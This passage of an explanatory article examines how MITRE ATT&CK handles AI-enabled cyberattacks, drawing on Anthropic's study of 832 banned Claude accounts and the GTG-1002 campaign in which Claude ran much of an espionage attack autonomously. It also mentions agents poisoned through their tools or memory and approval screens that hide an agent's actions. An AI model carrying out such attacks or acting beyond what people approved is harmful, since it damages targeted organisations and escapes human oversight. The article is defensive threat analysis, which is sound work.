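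How the researchers compiled the list probably also made the frameworks look worse. They had generative AI produce about 1,700 candidate threats and explain how each differed from risks already documented for single AI systems. This favours threats that existing frameworks are likely to lack. One certified professional then did the first review.

Many of the threats also aren't attacker techniques. For example, an approval screen may ask an employee to approve "Update customer record" without showing that the agent will change a live database directly. Or a workflow may send people so many approval requests that they stop reading them. An attacker could exploit either design weakness, but both could cause harm without an attacker. ATLAS could therefore score badly on such threats and still describe attacks well.

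### What 832 banned accounts asked for

Attackers also use AI. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, analysed 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026 (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*). The researchers summarised what each account did and mapped the summaries onto version 18 of ATT&CK, which produced 13,873 observations across all 14 tactics.

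They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, adding up points for the actor's threat profile, how much the model contributed, and the actual or possible harm. The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second.

Anthropic sees a shift towards the later stages of attacks, though a small one. Requests involving account discovery, which usually happens inside a network, rose by 8.9%, while phishing fell by 8.6%. Most accounts still used Claude to prepare, with 67% using it to develop malware and only 6.5% using it for lateral movement. Four tactics that tend to come later (Privilege Escalation, Lateral Movement, Exfiltration and Impact) made up 8.7% of all observations, and Guru and colleagues say this pattern stayed stable throughout the year. They add that better detection may explain part of the rise in risk scores.

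The data show what people asked Claude to do, which may be only part of an attack. An intruder who is good at moving through networks might ask for help with malware and do the rest alone. The sample also includes only accounts that Anthropic caught and could describe in enough detail.

### Skill, breadth and danger

In Anthropic's data, the number of techniques an attacker used was only weakly linked to how skilled or dangerous the attacker was. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), republished by IT-Online, reports that the least skilled actors used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Anthropic says this is because AI can now perform technical tasks that an unskilled attacker couldn't do alone.

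The number of techniques was also a poor guide to the risk score. Guru and colleagues report a correlation of 0.27, so the number of techniques accounts for only about 7% of the variation in scores (0.27²). The median number was 16 in both halves of the year, so the rise in risk scores doesn't seem to come from people using more techniques.

Their main example is GTG-1002, Anthropic's name for a state-sponsored group whose espionage campaign the company disrupted and reported in November 2025. The group used 30 techniques across 13 tactics, about as many as dozens of medium-risk actors, and several low-risk actors used more than 30. Yet GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score of 100. According to Anthropic, the group stood out because it built software around Claude that let the model carry out much of the attack and decide what to do next. ATT&CK has no technique for such orchestration,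 and Guru and colleagues conclude that the matrix doesn't cover what makes these attackers dangerous.

This is good evidence against judging attackers by counting techniques, but it's weaker evidence against the matrix, because ATT&CK describes what attackers do rather than how dangerous they are. In the same data, lateral movement, one of ATT&CK's tactics, was the strongest marker of high risk. The 54 accounts that used Claude for it had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Some of that difference may come from the scoring itself, because Anthropic appears to give such techniques a high weight.

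### What MITRE has added to ATT&CK

MITRE had started adding AI-related material before Anthropic published its analysis. Version 19, released in April 2026, has an entry for the campaign that Anthropic disrupted. According to the entry, as reproduced by the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, the operators targeted about 30 organisations and used Claude to automate their work with minimal human involvement. The security company SCYTHE lists Generate Content and Query Public AI Services among the new techniques in version 19.

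In version 20, released in October, MITRE added more AI-related techniques and a campaign entry for an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. A campaign entry helps with tracing because it lists the techniques used in one operation alongside a description of how the attackers worked. Analysts can use that description to record that an attack was largely automated, even though automation has no technique number.

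These changes also make it harder to repeat Anthropic's count. Defense Evasion was the most common tactic in its data, with 84% of accounts using Claude for it. MITRE split that tactic in version 19, so anyone comparing next year's accounts with these would first have to relabel many of the observations.

### New techniques or a different kind of record?

One view is that MITRE only needs to keep adding techniques. Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026) argues that ATT&CK focuses on behaviour, not tools, and that AI makes attacks faster and cheaper without changing the underlying actions. A description in version 19, available from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, supports this because it covers creating written material such as phishing messages, whether the attacker writes it, pays someone else to write it or uses AI. If the victim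 receives the same email in each case, a separate technique for AI would add little.

This approach has worked reasonably well for attacks on agents, because poisoning an agent's tools or memory is a new action. It works less well for speed. Suppose two intruders take the same five steps, and the security team takes three hours to investigate the first alert. One intruder waits a day between steps, so the team can stop the attack before the second step. The other uses an agent that needs five minutes between steps and finishes in 20 minutes. The matrix would show the same five cells for both attacks, although only an automatic defence could have helped against the second.

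A matrix also leaves out coordination. A hundred agents trying stolen passwords at once would fill the same cell as one person trying them slowly. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation run by OpenAI.

Guru and colleagues propose adding categories to ATT&CK for autonomous decisions and orchestration, which would cut across the existing techniques. This makes more sense than adding a technique called "orchestration", because autonomy describes how an attacker chose and connected the steps. But analysts would need to know what evidence justifies applying these categories. Anthropic could read the instructions that GTG-1002 gave Claude, whereas a victim would see mostly logins, commands and network traffic. Speed alone wouldn't be enough evidence, since attackers have long used scripts that run faster than any person could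 type.

Until MITRE defines such categories, a team could add three facts to its record of an attack: the time between steps, how many accounts or machines were active at once, and whether a person or a program seems to have chosen each step. The first two come from ordinary logs, but the third is often a guess and needs a confidence value, like any other label. If the attacker used a commercial AI model, the company that runs it may be the only one able to confirm who or what chose the steps.
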